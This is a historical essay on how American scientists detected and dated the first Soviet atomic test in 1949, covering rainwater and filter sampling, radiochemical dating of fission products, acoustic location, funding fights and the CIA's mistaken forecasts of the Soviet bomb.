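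The Naval Research Laboratory got the idea of collecting rainwater by accident. Early in 1948, its physicists put a large radiation counter on a roof and noticed that the reading rose whenever it rained. When they placed a shallow tray over the counter, the reading rose as the tray filled. Rain was washing natural radioactivity out of the air, and it would presumably do the same with fission products.

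City waterworks already knew how to remove particles from water. Luther Lockhart, one of the laboratory's chemists, visited the reservoir that supplied Washington. Workers there added a fifth of a gram of aluminium sulphate per gallon, which formed clumps that carried silt to the bottom. His superior, Peter King, estimated that the same treatment could concentrate radioactive material ten-million-fold. In June 1948 Lockhart tried it in the Virgin Islands, where people stored rainwater in concrete cisterns. He reduced 2,500 gallons to five gallons of sludge, in which the laboratory found yttrium and cerium isotopes in the proportions expected from the Eniwetok explosions.

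Stored water could also record past tests. In July another chemist, Jack Kane, sampled ponds on Shemya, at the western end of the Aleutians, and on Kodiak Island, off southern Alaska. He found no fission products. Friedman and colleagues take this as proof that the Soviet Union had exploded no bomb in the air for several years, but the evidence is weaker than that, because Kane found no trace of the recent American tests either. Debris could evidently cross the northern Pacific without leaving a detectable amount in the ponds, or miss the area altogether.

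For a permanent station the laboratory needed a large, clean surface. King had the janitors scrub his building's roof, but the next rain still washed down high levels of fission products, because the roofing had soaked up fallout from earlier American tests and was slowly releasing it. The Navy therefore bought corrugated aluminium roofs of 1,000 square feet each and put them up at Kodiak and in Washington, with gutters leading to tanks that held several hundred gallons. If a radioactive cloud passed over Kodiak in dry weather, the staff could wash the roof to collect the dust. The project, called Rainbarrel, was ready by April 1949.

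A roof could collect far more debris than a filter. The column of air above 1,000 square feet of roof, up to a height of 5 kilometres, contains about 460,000 cubic metres, or 200 times as much as one filter paper sampled in three hours. If rain washed out only a tenth of the debris in that column, the tank would receive 20 times as much as the paper would from equally contaminated air. In September 1949 the Kodiak station supplied some of the most radioactive samples of Joe-1's debris. The Air Force criticised the method because the staff had to wait for the cloud and then for rain. Friedman and colleagues reply that in all the later years of the project it always rained when they needed it.

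### The fight over money

Eisenhower's directive came without funds, so the Air Force had to borrow for the 1948 trial. Strauss helped arrange a loan of money left over from the wartime bomb programme, and other agencies advanced the rest. That August, after the trial, AFOAT-1 submitted a research and development programme that would have cost $30 million in its first year.

The request went to the Research and Development Board's Committee on Atomic Energy, which Oppenheimer chaired. The committee approved only the work on nuclear debris and some studies on telling explosions from earthquakes. It rejected further acoustic research, judging that the method showed little promise at long range and gave ambiguous signals compared with radiochemical evidence. Five months earlier Oppenheimer had dismissed debris collection and defended seismic data, but the results from Eniwetok had evidently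 changed his mind about debris. AFOAT-1 asked another of the Board's committees to review the decision, but the Board backed Oppenheimer's committee, and the $30 million shrank to $12 million and then to $6 million.

The committee had a good case in 1948, because acoustic detection had not reached the necessary range. When Joe-1 exploded a year later, debris provided the proof, and the microphones yielded nothing in time to help. But the committee was short-sighted about location, because debris is a poor guide to where a test took place. By July 1951 a panel of the same Board had concluded that radiochemical methods could not locate a test and that acoustic research was important for that purpose. That September, Burr reports, the acoustic network placed the second Soviet test very close to Semipalatinsk.

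Friedman and colleagues describe the Navy's own grievance, which was that they asked for $80,000 to build a network of rainwater stations while AFOAT-1 wanted $32 million to fly filter papers on B-29s. The two figures are not directly comparable. The $32 million is probably the same request that Northrup and Rock put at $30 million, which covered research on several methods, including acoustic detection. Rainwater stations also could not have replaced the aircraft, which could fly out to meet a cloud and follow it. Still, the Navy's figure shows that a second, independent source of samples was very cheap.

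In March 1949 Vandenberg, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, took the dispute to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They sent a memorandum to the Board, which found it too vague to act on and appointed a new panel of consultants to study the question for several months. Meanwhile, the Committee on Atomic Energy declared, over the Air Force's objection, that the money for long-range detection would be better spent on other things.

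The panel reported in September, while chemists were analysing the debris of Joe-1. It recommended ending the research programme and cutting the year's budget to a level $1.7 million below what AFOAT-1 had already committed. By 16 September the recommendation had reached the Board, which ordered a stop to further spending. AFOAT-1 could now point to the debris its filters had caught, and the Board's chairman, Karl Compton, reversed the order.

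The cut might not have grounded the aircraft, since they also flew for the weather service. But the filter papers from those flights were of little use without people to measure their radioactivity and analyse them. If the test had come a few months later, AFOAT-1 might have had much less money for that work. Instead, the Air Force obtained the funds for a full network, including the acoustic stations that Oppenheimer's committee had opposed.

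## From a filter paper to a plutonium bomb

Lieutenant Robert Johnson flew the WB-29 that brought the first radioactive filter papers from Japan to Alaska on Saturday 3 September 1949. Gordin (2009), in *To Catch a Bug*, and Northrup and Rock both give readings of 85 and 153 counts per minute; the alert threshold was 50. The higher reading was about three times the threshold, not four times as Invention & Technology reports. The news reached AFOAT-1's data centre in Washington shortly after dinner that evening and became Alert 112.

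### A hundred and eleven false alarms

None of the previous 111 alerts had been caused by a bomb. Gordin writes that radioactivity had passed 50 counts per minute 111 times, which cannot be quite right, because the threshold was 100 until August. Northrup and Rock list volcanoes, earthquakes and variations in natural radioactivity among the causes of the alerts. An earthquake does not make a filter paper radioactive, so some of the alerts probably came from the network's seismographs. As late as mid-August, AFOAT-1 alerted the Naval Research Laboratory to a possible test, but Friedman and colleagues recall that the laboratory's instruments found no bomb debris.

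With that record, one more alert was weak evidence. But the false alarms had given Tracerlab plenty of practice.

### Watching the papers decay

The stronger paper took three days to reach Tracerlab's laboratory in Berkeley, California. The Alaskan station kept the weaker one and measured its radioactivity repeatedly. Staff in Washington plotted the results through the Labor Day weekend to see how fast the radioactivity was falling, because each possible source decays at its own rate. The table shows how much of the first reading would remain for four of these sources.

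| Source of the radioactivity | After 4 hours | After 1 day | After 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon (lead-214, half-life 27 minutes) | 0.2% | None | None |
| Thoron (lead-212, half-life 10.6 hours) | 77% | 21% | 4% |
| Fission debris 5 days old | 96% | 80% | 67% |
| Debris from the 1948 tests | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Thoron is a form of radon that comes from thorium in the ground. Its decay products remain after the four-hour wait that removes ordinary radon, but a day of counting is enough to identify them. Old debris from Eniwetok, which had caused some of the false alarms, would have shown almost no change in radioactivity over the weekend.

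The rate of decay also gives a rough age. Under the t^−1.2 rule, if a filter paper loses 20 per cent of its activity in a day, its debris was about five days old when that day began. A loss of 15 per cent would mean seven days, and 25 per cent would mean less than four. At 85 counts per minute, the station could hardly measure the loss more precisely than to within five percentage points either way.

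Northrup and Rock write that each new measurement made it clearer that the air contained fresh fission products. The staff still found it hard to believe that these came from a bomb. A chart left over from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for the first Soviet test.

### The search for more debris

The staff did not know whether the aircraft had met the front or the tail of a radioactive cloud. They arranged flights from Alaska to Hawaii on Sunday and from California to Alaska on Monday, and both found debris. By Monday evening they also had a reading of 1,000 counts per minute from an aircraft out of Guam that had flown at 10,000 feet over the North Pacific.

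Between 3 and 16 September, the Air Force flew 92 special missions on top of its regular patrols. They covered the area from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles and brought back more than 500 radioactive samples. Of these, 167 gave over 1,000 counts per minute.

The chemists needed highly radioactive samples more than they needed a large number of them. If a counter registered one decay in ten, a paper giving 153 counts per minute held about two million atoms of barium-140, weighing less than a millionth of a billionth of a gram in total. Once separated, those atoms would have produced about 7 counts per minute, too few to time their decay accurately. A paper giving 1,000 counts per minute held six or seven times as many atoms.

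Meanwhile, the cloud crossed North America, where counters on the ground began to register it by 9 September, and moved out over the Atlantic. AFOAT-1 got Truman's approval to tell the British. On 10 September, over a teletype link to the American Embassy in London, it warned them that the radioactive air would soon pass north of Scotland. AFOAT-1 expected about a quarter of a decay per minute in each cubic foot. An American filter exposed to that air for three hours would have given about 1,700 counts per minute, assuming again that the counter registered one decay in ten.

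Burr notes that Britain's next scheduled sampling flight was not until 14 September, so without the warning Britain might have missed important evidence. The extra flights found the cloud. According to the British report, the most radioactive filters had collected roughly 20 times as much radioactive material as British flights had after any of the 1948 tests. That ratio doesn't measure the bombs' relative power, because Joe-1's debris had crossed the Atlantic at British latitudes, while the winds had probably carried little from Eniwetok so far north.

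### Barium, cerium and molybdenum

Tracerlab telephoned Washington at 3:30 a.m. on Wednesday 7 September to report finding radioactive barium and cerium. It called again before nine o'clock to report molybdenum as well.

To find a few million atoms of radioactive barium in a dissolved filter paper, a chemist adds a few milligrams of ordinary barium, called a carrier. The two behave the same way chemically, so they stay together through every step. The chemist turns the barium into a solid that settles out of the solution, then weighs it to see how much of the carrier remains. If 80 per cent of the carrier is left, so is about 80 per cent of the radioactive barium. Finally, the chemist puts the solid under a radiation counter and measures how quickly its activity falls. If the activity halves every 12.75 days, the radioactive barium is barium-140.

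A single such isotope could have come from a laboratory spill, but fission produces a whole family of isotopes. Their proportions depend almost entirely on which nucleus splits, and slightly on the speed of the neutrons. Every hundred plutonium-239 fissions produce about five atoms of barium-140, four of cerium-144 and six of molybdenum-99. If a sample contains all of these in the right proportions, after allowing for decay, only fission can explain it. Molybdenum-99 is short-lived, so its presence also shows that the fission was recent.

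Two entries in the published lists of what Tracerlab found look odd. Gordin includes protactinium-144, surely a slip for praseodymium-144, the decay product of cerium-144. Invention & Technology lists lead as a fission product, but fission does not produce measurable amounts of lead. Radioactive lead in the air comes from radon and thoron, so the chemists may have separated it to measure how much of the radioactivity was natural.

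### Counting back to the explosion

Barium-140 and cerium-144 also serve as a clock, because the barium decays much faster. If R₀ is the ratio of barium to cerium at the start and R the ratio t days later,

R/R₀ = 2^(−t/12.75) ÷ 2^(−t/285)

After 14 days, 46.7 per cent of the barium and 96.7 per cent of the cerium remain, so the ratio of barium to cerium has fallen to about 48 per cent of its starting value. A chemist who measures that value can conclude that fission occurred 14 days earlier. The ratio halves every 13.35 days, so the age in days is 13.35 × log₂(R₀/R), where R₀ is the starting ratio and R is the measured ratio.

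The method requires knowing the starting ratio, which depends on the fuel. Initially, there are about 32 barium-140 decays for every cerium-144 decay if the fuel is plutonium-239, and about 25 if it is uranium-235. A chemist who wrongly assumed uranium would conclude that a 14-day-old plutonium explosion was only 9 days old. Tracerlab needed reference samples to get this right, so it calibrated its methods on material that Los Alamos had irradiated.

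Measurement errors also affect the estimated date. A 10 per cent error in the barium–cerium ratio shifts it by nearly two days. The same error in the ratio of molybdenum-99 to zirconium-95 shifts it by only about ten hours, because that ratio falls much faster. But only 3 per cent of the molybdenum remains two weeks after an explosion, so the ratio that gives the most precise date is also the first to become hard to measure. Lloyd Zumwalt, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, recalled working through those two weeks on no more than four hours' sleep a day.

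### A volcano, Hanford or a Soviet accident

In a memorandum on 9 September, two days after Tracerlab's calls, Hillenkoetter, now director of the CIA, still listed a volcano, gases from Hanford, and waste or an explosion at a Soviet atomic plant as alternatives to a bomb. Lynch (2019), in *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test*, concludes from this memorandum that American intelligence knew something strange had happened but could not say what. That was true of Hillenkoetter, but the chemists already knew much more than he did.

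It was reasonable to suspect the volcano. Intelligence reports placed an eruption in the northern Japanese islands on 2 September, the day before the flight, and Hillenkoetter thought its radioactivity could well have entered the air there. Barium-140 and molybdenum-99 ruled the volcano out. The decay measurements alone might not have, because volcanic gas carries bismuth-210, whose five-day half-life is long enough for it to be mistaken for fresh debris at a low count rate.

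Hanford could have been responsible only if low winds had carried its gases west over the Pacific and higher winds had then brought them back. The gases also had the wrong composition. They escaped when workers dissolved used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, and consisted mainly of elements that evaporate easily, such as iodine and xenon. Barium, cerium and zirconium stay behind in the liquid. Workers also let the fuel stand for weeks before dissolving it, and after 30 days only 0.05 per cent of its molybdenum-99 would have remained.

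The molybdenum is equally strong evidence against stored waste from a Soviet plant. A sudden accident in a running Soviet reactor was the hardest alternative to exclude, because such a reactor contains fresh molybdenum. The chemists could still recognise its debris by dating it with different pairs of isotopes, which would give the same age for bomb debris. Suppose a reactor has run steadily for 100 days and then bursts. Its barium-140 has long been decaying as fast as it forms, while its cerium-144 is still building up. A chemist who treated the debris as coming from a single explosion would get an age of 30 days from barium and cerium, but only 8 days from molybdenum and barium.

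Tracerlab called these ages "radioactive birthdays" and, according to Invention & Technology, accepted an explosion only if they all agreed. The ages of the September fission products did agree. This did not quite prove an explosion, because the measurements had errors and an accident at a reactor that had just started up would also release few old isotopes. Such a reactor, however, would have produced far fewer fission products of any kind, unless the accident was nearly as violent as a bomb.

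### Neptunium and the uranium shell

Bomb debris also contains atoms that absorbed a neutron without splitting. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which turns into neptunium-239 within hours. Neptunium-239 then decays into plutonium-239 with a half-life of 2.4 days. If neptunium-239 is present in the air, uranium-238 must have absorbed neutrons in the last couple of weeks.

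Tracerlab could detect neptunium but had no calibration for it. A counter registers a different share of each isotope's decays, depending on the energy of the beta particles, so the chemists needed a reference sample to convert counts into atoms. After a hurried call from AFOAT-1, Los Alamos irradiated a sample over the weekend of 10 September, and Tracerlab had it on Monday. By then, two weeks after the explosion, less than 2 per cent of the neptunium in the debris was left.

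Northrup and Rock report that the calibration let the analysts conclude firmly that the Soviet device contained normal uranium. The number of neptunium atoms per fission shows how much uranium-238 the neutrons hit, and a heavy uranium shell around the core would have intercepted many of them. Neptunium alone does not point to a bomb, because reactors constantly make it as a step in producing plutonium.

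### Plutonium in the rain

AFOAT-1 concluded in its report of 19 September that the bomb had a plutonium core. Fission products could have shown this before anyone had isolated plutonium. The isotopes the analysts identified included two of ruthenium, probably ruthenium-103 and ruthenium-106. Plutonium fission produces a ratio of ruthenium-106 to ruthenium-103 about five times as high as uranium-235 fission does. Because both isotopes are the same element, they condense together in the fireball and stay together in the laboratory, so a chemist who loses half the ruthenium still gets the right ratio.

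The best samples for finding the plutonium itself came from the Navy's rainwater station at Kodiak. Its gamma-ray detector picked up strong signals in the rain of 6–12 and 13–17 September. The staff treated the water to settle out the debris, and special flights carried the sludge to Washington. The sludge yielded tens of thousands of counts per minute from each of the major fission products. The Air Force had also asked the Navy's chemists to analyse a filter paper from the Japan–Alaska route, but they set it aside because it gave only a few counts per minute and they did not want to neglect the Kodiak material.

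Plutonium-239 decays by emitting alpha particles, each made of two protons and two neutrons. Two Navy chemists, Richard Baus and Luther Lockhart, separated a plutonium fraction that gave about 10 alpha counts per minute. If it was nearly all plutonium-239, it weighed about a ten-billionth of a gram. Their colleague Maurice Shapiro then recorded the alpha particles' tracks in thick photographic emulsion. An alpha particle's energy depends on the isotope that emits it, and a more energetic particle leaves a longer track. Friedman and colleagues report that the track lengths were consistent with plutonium. Some natural isotopes emit alpha particles of nearly the same energy, so the identification depended on the chemical separation as well as the tracks.

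This still left open whether the plutonium came from a bomb or a reactor that had burst. Los Alamos purified the Navy's sample further, and a plutonium chemist at the University of California examined its isotopes. Their proportions depend on how many neutrons the plutonium was exposed to and how fast those neutrons were moving. Slow neutrons in a reactor gradually turn plutonium-239 into plutonium-240, while the fast neutrons in a bomb can also knock a neutron out of plutonium-239, leaving plutonium-238.

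According to Northrup and Rock, the composition indicated a nuclear explosion rather than a reactor accident. They do not give the proportions, and the difference may have been subtle, because the plutonium in a bomb also comes from a reactor. They also place this work after the main analysis, so it confirmed a conclusion AFOAT-1 had already reached.

The fact that the core was plutonium remained top secret for more than a dozen years. Sumner Pike, an Atomic Energy Commissioner, let it slip in an after-dinner speech in October 1949 with reporters in the room, but nobody printed it.

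### When it happened

The laboratories and offices involved gave different dates for the test. The estimates below come from Burr's account of the documents, except for the Navy's, which Friedman and colleagues quote.

| Office | Date of report | Estimated date of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| AFOAT-1 | 19 September | 27–30 August |
| Vandenberg | 22 September | 26–29 August |
| Naval Research Laboratory | 22 September | Probably not before 24 August |
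| Weather Bureau | 29 September | 27–29 August |
| Los Alamos | 4 October | Fission products probably a month old or less |

The bomb exploded at 1 a.m. Greenwich time on 29 August, when it was still the evening of the 28th in Washington. All the estimates are compatible with that time, but those from the Weather Bureau and Vandenberg barely included the right day. The Los Alamos estimate was the least precise. It could confirm that the fission was recent, but it came after Truman's announcement, too late to inform the decision to announce the test.

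Invention & Technology reports a much more precise result, with Tracerlab dating the explosion to midnight Greenwich time at the start of 29 August, an hour too early. The chemistry is very unlikely to have been that precise, because dating the explosion to the hour would have required knowing both the starting and the measured ratio of molybdenum to zirconium to about 1 per cent, which was unrealistic with Tracerlab's samples and reference data. Midnight at the start of 29 August is also the exact middle of AFOAT-1's four-day range. Tracerlab's figure was most likely a best estimate, with an uncertainty of about two days either way, that happened to be only an hour out.

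Gordin writes that the analysts settled on 27 August as the most probable date and that American officials believed it until the mid-1950s. If so, the analysts gave more weight to other evidence, most likely the winds, than to Tracerlab's best estimate.

### Running the wind backwards

Meteorologists traced the debris back from the places where aircraft had caught it, as they had in the 1948 trial, but they had no reliable wind measurements for the first part of its journey. They substituted the geostrophic wind, a theoretical wind that they could calculate from a pressure map. Air starts to flow from high pressure to low, but the Earth's rotation deflects it until it runs along the lines of equal pressure. Its speed is then

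v = Δp / (ρ × f × d)

where Δp is the pressure difference between two points a distance d apart across the flow, ρ is the density of the air and f is a factor that depends on latitude, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per second at 50 degrees north. At the altitude of the first successful flight, a difference of one millibar over 100 kilometres gives a wind of about 45 kilometres an hour, roughly the average speed that Joe-1's debris needed to reach Kamchatka in five days.

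Real winds depart from this value wherever the flow curves, speeds up or slows down. Gordin puts the possible error at 25 per cent in either direction, which could shift the calculated starting point by about 1,300 kilometres over a five-day journey of 5,300 kilometres. Uncertainty about the date added to the error, because the meteorologists had to know how far back to trace the wind. At 45 kilometres an hour, each day moved the starting point almost 1,100 kilometres further upwind, so the starting points calculated for 27 and 29 August would be more than 2,000 kilometres apart.

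Lester Machta, who led the Weather Bureau section that dealt with atomic matters, knew the first of these errors well. According to Physics Today's *Lester Machta*, he had finished a doctoral thesis in 1948 on how observed winds deviate from the geostrophic wind. He returned to the case in a 1992 paper, *Finding the Site of the First Soviet Nuclear Test in 1949*, which is listed in NOAA's *Nearly eight decades of the Air Resources Laboratory*.

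The analysts coloured maps of the Soviet Union in crayon to show how likely each area was to be the test site. The whole region ran from 35 to 170 degrees east, from just west of Moscow to beyond Kamchatka. That is about 9,700 kilometres at the latitude of Semipalatinsk, the actual site. Semipalatinsk lay inside the region, but Burr notes that AFOAT-1 ranked the site as a less likely area.

China, Mongolia and India also lie between those meridians, so the winds showed only that the debris came from Asia. The analysts could infer that the atomic bomb was Soviet because no other state there could have built one in 1949.

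### Two faint sounds

Analysts later narrowed this down using weak signals they found in the records of two acoustic stations. Sound locates an explosion far more accurately than debris does because it travels fast and at a fairly predictable speed. A pressure wave reaches the microphones in a group at slightly different times, and analysts can use those differences to work out which direction it came from. Lines drawn in those directions from two stations cross at the source. Analysts can then calculate the time of the explosion by dividing a station's distance from the source by the speed of sound and subtracting the result from the signal's arrival time.

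Northrup and Rock write that the records placed the test at Semipalatinsk at 1 a.m. Greenwich time, with a yield of about 20 kilotons. Burr adds that the analysts apparently determined the location to within 100 miles and the time to within 10 minutes. These margins are consistent, since a pressure wave travels about 110 miles in 10 minutes. It is less clear when the analysts found the signals. In Northrup and Rock's account, the discovery comes directly after Truman's announcement, which is hard to reconcile with Gordin's statement that until the mid-1950s officials believed the test took place on 27 August.

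The yield estimate probably came from these signals too. Invention & Technology says that the amount of debris and the weather patterns had already provided a decent estimate of about 20 kilotons, but Northrup and Rock say that nobody could determine the yield closely without acoustic and seismic data. Their account is more convincing because the concentration of debris varied enormously across the cloud. Even in 1957, American officials told Canada that their yield estimates were normally reliable only to within a factor of two.

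### The Bush panel

John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, later said that by 14 September 95 per cent of the experts working on the data were convinced that a bomb had produced the debris. The Air Force wanted a second opinion before telling the President, so it asked Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, to chair a panel that included Oppenheimer. Zumwalt and Henriques presented Tracerlab's results, and the panel also heard from Los Alamos, the Navy and the British.

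Burr and Gordin disagree about how much those other results mattered. Burr calls the Navy's rainwater data critically important to the scientific consensus, while Gordin thinks AFOAT-1 based its conclusions on its own filters and Tracerlab's analysis and added the Navy and British findings almost as an afterthought. Gordin is probably right about the date, since the Navy could offer little more than a lower limit. But the Navy had collected its samples by a different method and analysed them in its own laboratory, so its results made it very unlikely that a contaminated aircraft or a mistake at Tracerlab had produced the evidence.

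The panel wrote to Vandenberg on 20 September that the observations were "consistent with the view that" the fission products came from an atomic bomb similar in composition to the plutonium bomb the United States had tested at Alamogordo, New Mexico, in July 1945. It had considered various other explanations and found none "technically likely". The panel said it believed an atomic bomb had exploded.

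Vandenberg was firmer when he forwarded the letter to Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, along with the U.S. Air Force's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1949). He too wrote that he believed a bomb had exploded, but he based this on "positive information" from the detection system and said that American and British scientists had confirmed it. The panel had not ruled out every alternative, but it pointed out that the unlikely ones still compatible with the chemistry required enough plutonium for an atomic bomb, so even if the experts were wrong about the explosion, the Soviet Union had the material to make a bomb.

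## Why the estimates said 1953, and what the detection changed

On 20 September 1949, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates produced a paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The same day, the Bush panel wrote that it believed one had exploded. Burr attributes the mistaken estimate to the office's lack of contact with scientific intelligence. Secrecy may also explain it, since only about 300 people knew of the debris and those who wrote the paper may not have been among them.

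The chemists had to explain radioactivity that was already in the air, while the CIA's analysts had to estimate, from scraps of information about mines, factories and scientists, when the Soviet Union would be able to build a bomb. Debris could not help the analysts, because a bomb leaves none until it explodes. The filters over the Pacific held no evidence of the Soviet test before it took place on the morning of 29 August.

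### Three years of estimates

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces the forecasts to October 1946, when the office gave the subject one paragraph in a survey of Soviet weapons. The survey called any such projection "at best educated guesswork".

| Date of estimate | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
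| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Steury observes that the forecasts became less accurate as they became more precise. Joe-1 exploded ten months before the earliest date that analysts in 1949 considered possible, and 46 months before the date they considered most probable.

Hillenkoetter (1948), in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, told Truman that a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible", and that the Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence staffs of the State Department, Army and Air Force agreed with the CIA. British intelligence made a closer forecast that month, January 1951. Friedman and colleagues write that in 1947 American naval intelligence had put the earliest date at 1952.

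AFOAT-1 was lucky that nobody had timed the detection system to match these forecasts. Northrup and Rock remark that it was operating two years before the earliest date anyone expected a Soviet test. They were probably thinking of a July 1949 interagency estimate, which gave mid-1951 as the earliest date if the Soviet Union was using only one method to make its bomb fuel.

### From the first reactor to the first bomb

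Many of the analysts came from the intelligence section of the wartime American bomb project. One of them, Lowenhaupt, recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that engineers ran the section and treated a foreign bomb programme like a construction job. They worked out the shortest time the tasks could take, then allowed for delays, which is probably why the later estimates contained two dates.

The analysts based their estimate of the shortest possible time on the American record. The first American reactor, which was small and experimental, started up in December 1942, and the first American bomb exploded thirty-one and a half months later. In June 1947 the analysts judged that the Soviet Union had enough uranium metal for, at most, a reactor of that kind. If the Soviets then moved as fast as the Americans had, they could have a bomb in January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute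 lower limit". By 1949 the analysts believed that the Soviet reactor had started in mid- to late 1947. Adding the same interval gives a date in the first half of 1950.

The dates suggest that American experience provided a valid timeline for the Soviet programme, at least for this stage, although Steury argues that it did not. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and Joe-1 exploded 32 months later. That was only about three weeks longer than the United States had taken to get from a first reactor to a first bomb. The match is partly chance, because Soviet engineers had poorer ore and a country wrecked by war, while the Americans had no proven design to copy. If the analysts had known when the reactor started, their own rule would have put the first Soviet test in early August 1949.

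The analysts' larger mistake was allowing too much time for delays. They assumed the Soviet Union could at best match the American pace, then added three years, mainly because they thought it was short of uranium and equipment.

### Ore and export controls

The United States had a near-monopoly on high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium. Soviet ore often contained only one or two per cent, so the Soviet Union had to process 25 to 50 times as much ore to get the same amount of metal. This made uranium expensive, but a government that put the bomb first could afford it.

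By the analysts' own figures, the Soviet Union also had enough uranium for a first bomb. In June 1947 they estimated that it already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains about 436 tons of uranium. They later assumed that a ton of uranium fuel would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. At that rate, producing the roughly 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb would take 15 to 30 tons of fuel. A reactor needs much more fuel than that to run at all, but Lowenhaupt says only 200 tons were needed to start two big ones.

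A shortage of ore could therefore limit how many bombs the Soviet Union built, but it was a poor reason to expect the first one late. Hillenkoetter's memorandum of July 1948 fits this reading. His geological consultants had just concluded that Soviet reserves were larger than they had thought, and he raised the forecast for 1955 but did not change the dates for the first bomb. The new forecast was at most 20 bombs if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950, about ten a year in both cases.

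The belief that export controls were slowing the Soviet programme had even less basis. In April 1946 the United States restricted exports of vacuum pumps, which stopped an order that the Soviet trading agency in New York had just placed. The following year the American command in Germany stopped sending pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone. By March 1948, CIA analysts assumed that a lack of equipment was keeping Soviet atomic plants running close to capacity, and Steury thinks this assumption probably explains why the estimated date slipped to 1953. Lowenhaupt, whose section had pressed for the controls, later doubted whether they had slowed the programme at all. He was more confident that they had led factories in the Soviet bloc to make a wider range of equipment themselves.

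### What the analysts left out

The analysts made no allowance for espionage. According to Steury, the CIA did not believe that the Soviet Union had benefited from its spies in the American bomb project, and held that view until at least July 1950, five months after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. The analysts also gave too little weight to what the United States had published in 1945 about its project, and to the knowledge that a bomb would work, which let Soviet leaders commit to huge plants without wondering whether the physics was sound.

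The estimates also left out German specialists, though this was a smaller omission. Western intelligence had tracked several of them to the Soviet Union, including Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the German wartime project. Steury thinks German help should have worried the analysts more because he believes, wrongly, that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had nearly succeeded in making a bomb by the end of the war. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how American intelligence discovered in 1944 that the German project was far behind. Riehl's group had useful knowledge of how to make uranium metal, but nobody in Germany could have taught the Soviet Union how to build a bomb.

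The Soviet Union was also mining new deposits in the Urals by 1946. The analysts understandably missed these mines, since they had no direct evidence of them, but they did have evidence that Soviet factories were preparing to use far more uranium than the ore estimate allowed.

### Thirty tons of calcium a month

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told the Americans in Berlin that his plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. He thought that it slowed something down in the production of atomic explosive. In fact, chemists use calcium to extract uranium metal from its compounds. With uranium fluoride, the reaction is

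UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂

The calcium combines with the fluorine and leaves the uranium. By weight, 80 parts of calcium free 238 parts of uranium, so a ton of calcium can yield almost three tons of metal.

By mid-January 1947 the Americans had confirmed the story and learned that the Soviet order was for 30 tons of calcium a month. The entire United States made three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes. The quantity alone was not conclusive, because German industry had used about five tons a month for radio tubes during the war, and another 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. But the radio-tube calcium was only 95 per cent pure, while the Soviet Union wanted calcium with less than one part per million of boron, which Bitterfeld had to distil. No ordinary customer needed tons of calcium that pure, but a reactor program did, because boron absorbs neutrons and even traces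 of it in the uranium can stop a reactor.

The Americans also found out where the calcium was going. Adolf Krebs, a physicist whom the Russians had interviewed for a job, reported that Riehl was producing uranium at Elektrostal, a town 40 miles east of Moscow. A source with access to Bitterfeld's records then provided papers showing that three railway wagons of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. Chemists in Iowa analysed samples and found the distilled calcium good enough for American reactors.

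The Soviet Union planned to copy the plant at home. Lowenhaupt writes that a plant of this size would produce about 25 tons of pure calcium a month after distillation. In theory that is enough for 74 tons of uranium, but the analysts allowed for losses and estimated 50 to 60. At 60 tons a month, the Soviet Union would have used up all the uranium in the 1947 ore estimate in less than four years.

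In June 1947 the analysts had to choose between the calcium evidence and the ore estimate. They wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts, that known ore reserves could not support a project of this size, and that the project was not going well. Lowenhaupt recalls that they did not consider that Soviet planners might know their own uranium supply and that the ore estimate might be too low, an omission he calls hubris.

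Steury finds it incredible that the CIA paid so little attention to Bitterfeld. Lowenhaupt's account is kinder and, since he worked on the estimates, probably closer to what happened. The analysts did use the calcium figures in 1948 and 1949, but they compromised between those and the ore estimates. By mid-1949 the stockpile of distilled calcium could have produced 1,500 tons of uranium, while the ore estimate gave 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. The analysts settled on a single reactor of 250 megawatts. They learned in 1956 that the first Soviet production reactor had a capacity of 100 megawatts, so their compromise had not underestimated the reactor capacity behind the first bomb.

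The tonnage indicated how large the Soviet programme would become, but not when a bomb would be ready. The purity limits that the Russians sent to Bitterfeld were a better clue to the date. The Russians had calculated the limits they sent in November 1946 from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. The analysts guessed that Soviet physicists had been experimenting with a small section of a reactor, but the physicists had had a whole reactor running since Christmas. The wrong guess put the analysts about six months behind.

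The British had an agent inside the Bitterfeld plant who supplied shipping figures box by box, and in 1948 they and the Americans planned to have him sabotage the calcium by adding boron. Only one-fifth of ordinary boron is boron-10, the isotope that absorbs neutrons, but the Americans had a supply that was nearly nine-tenths boron-10, so the agent could do the same damage with a much smaller, less noticeable amount. Then the plant stopped distilling calcium for a year, and the agent decided that he would be caught and refused to add enough. After Joe-1, the boron went back into storage in the United States.

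### The inquest

On 29 September 1949 Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence" in estimating Soviet progress. He was referring to forecasts of uranium supply based on pre-war geology. His criticism of the ore estimate is fair, but he did not mention the export controls or the spies.

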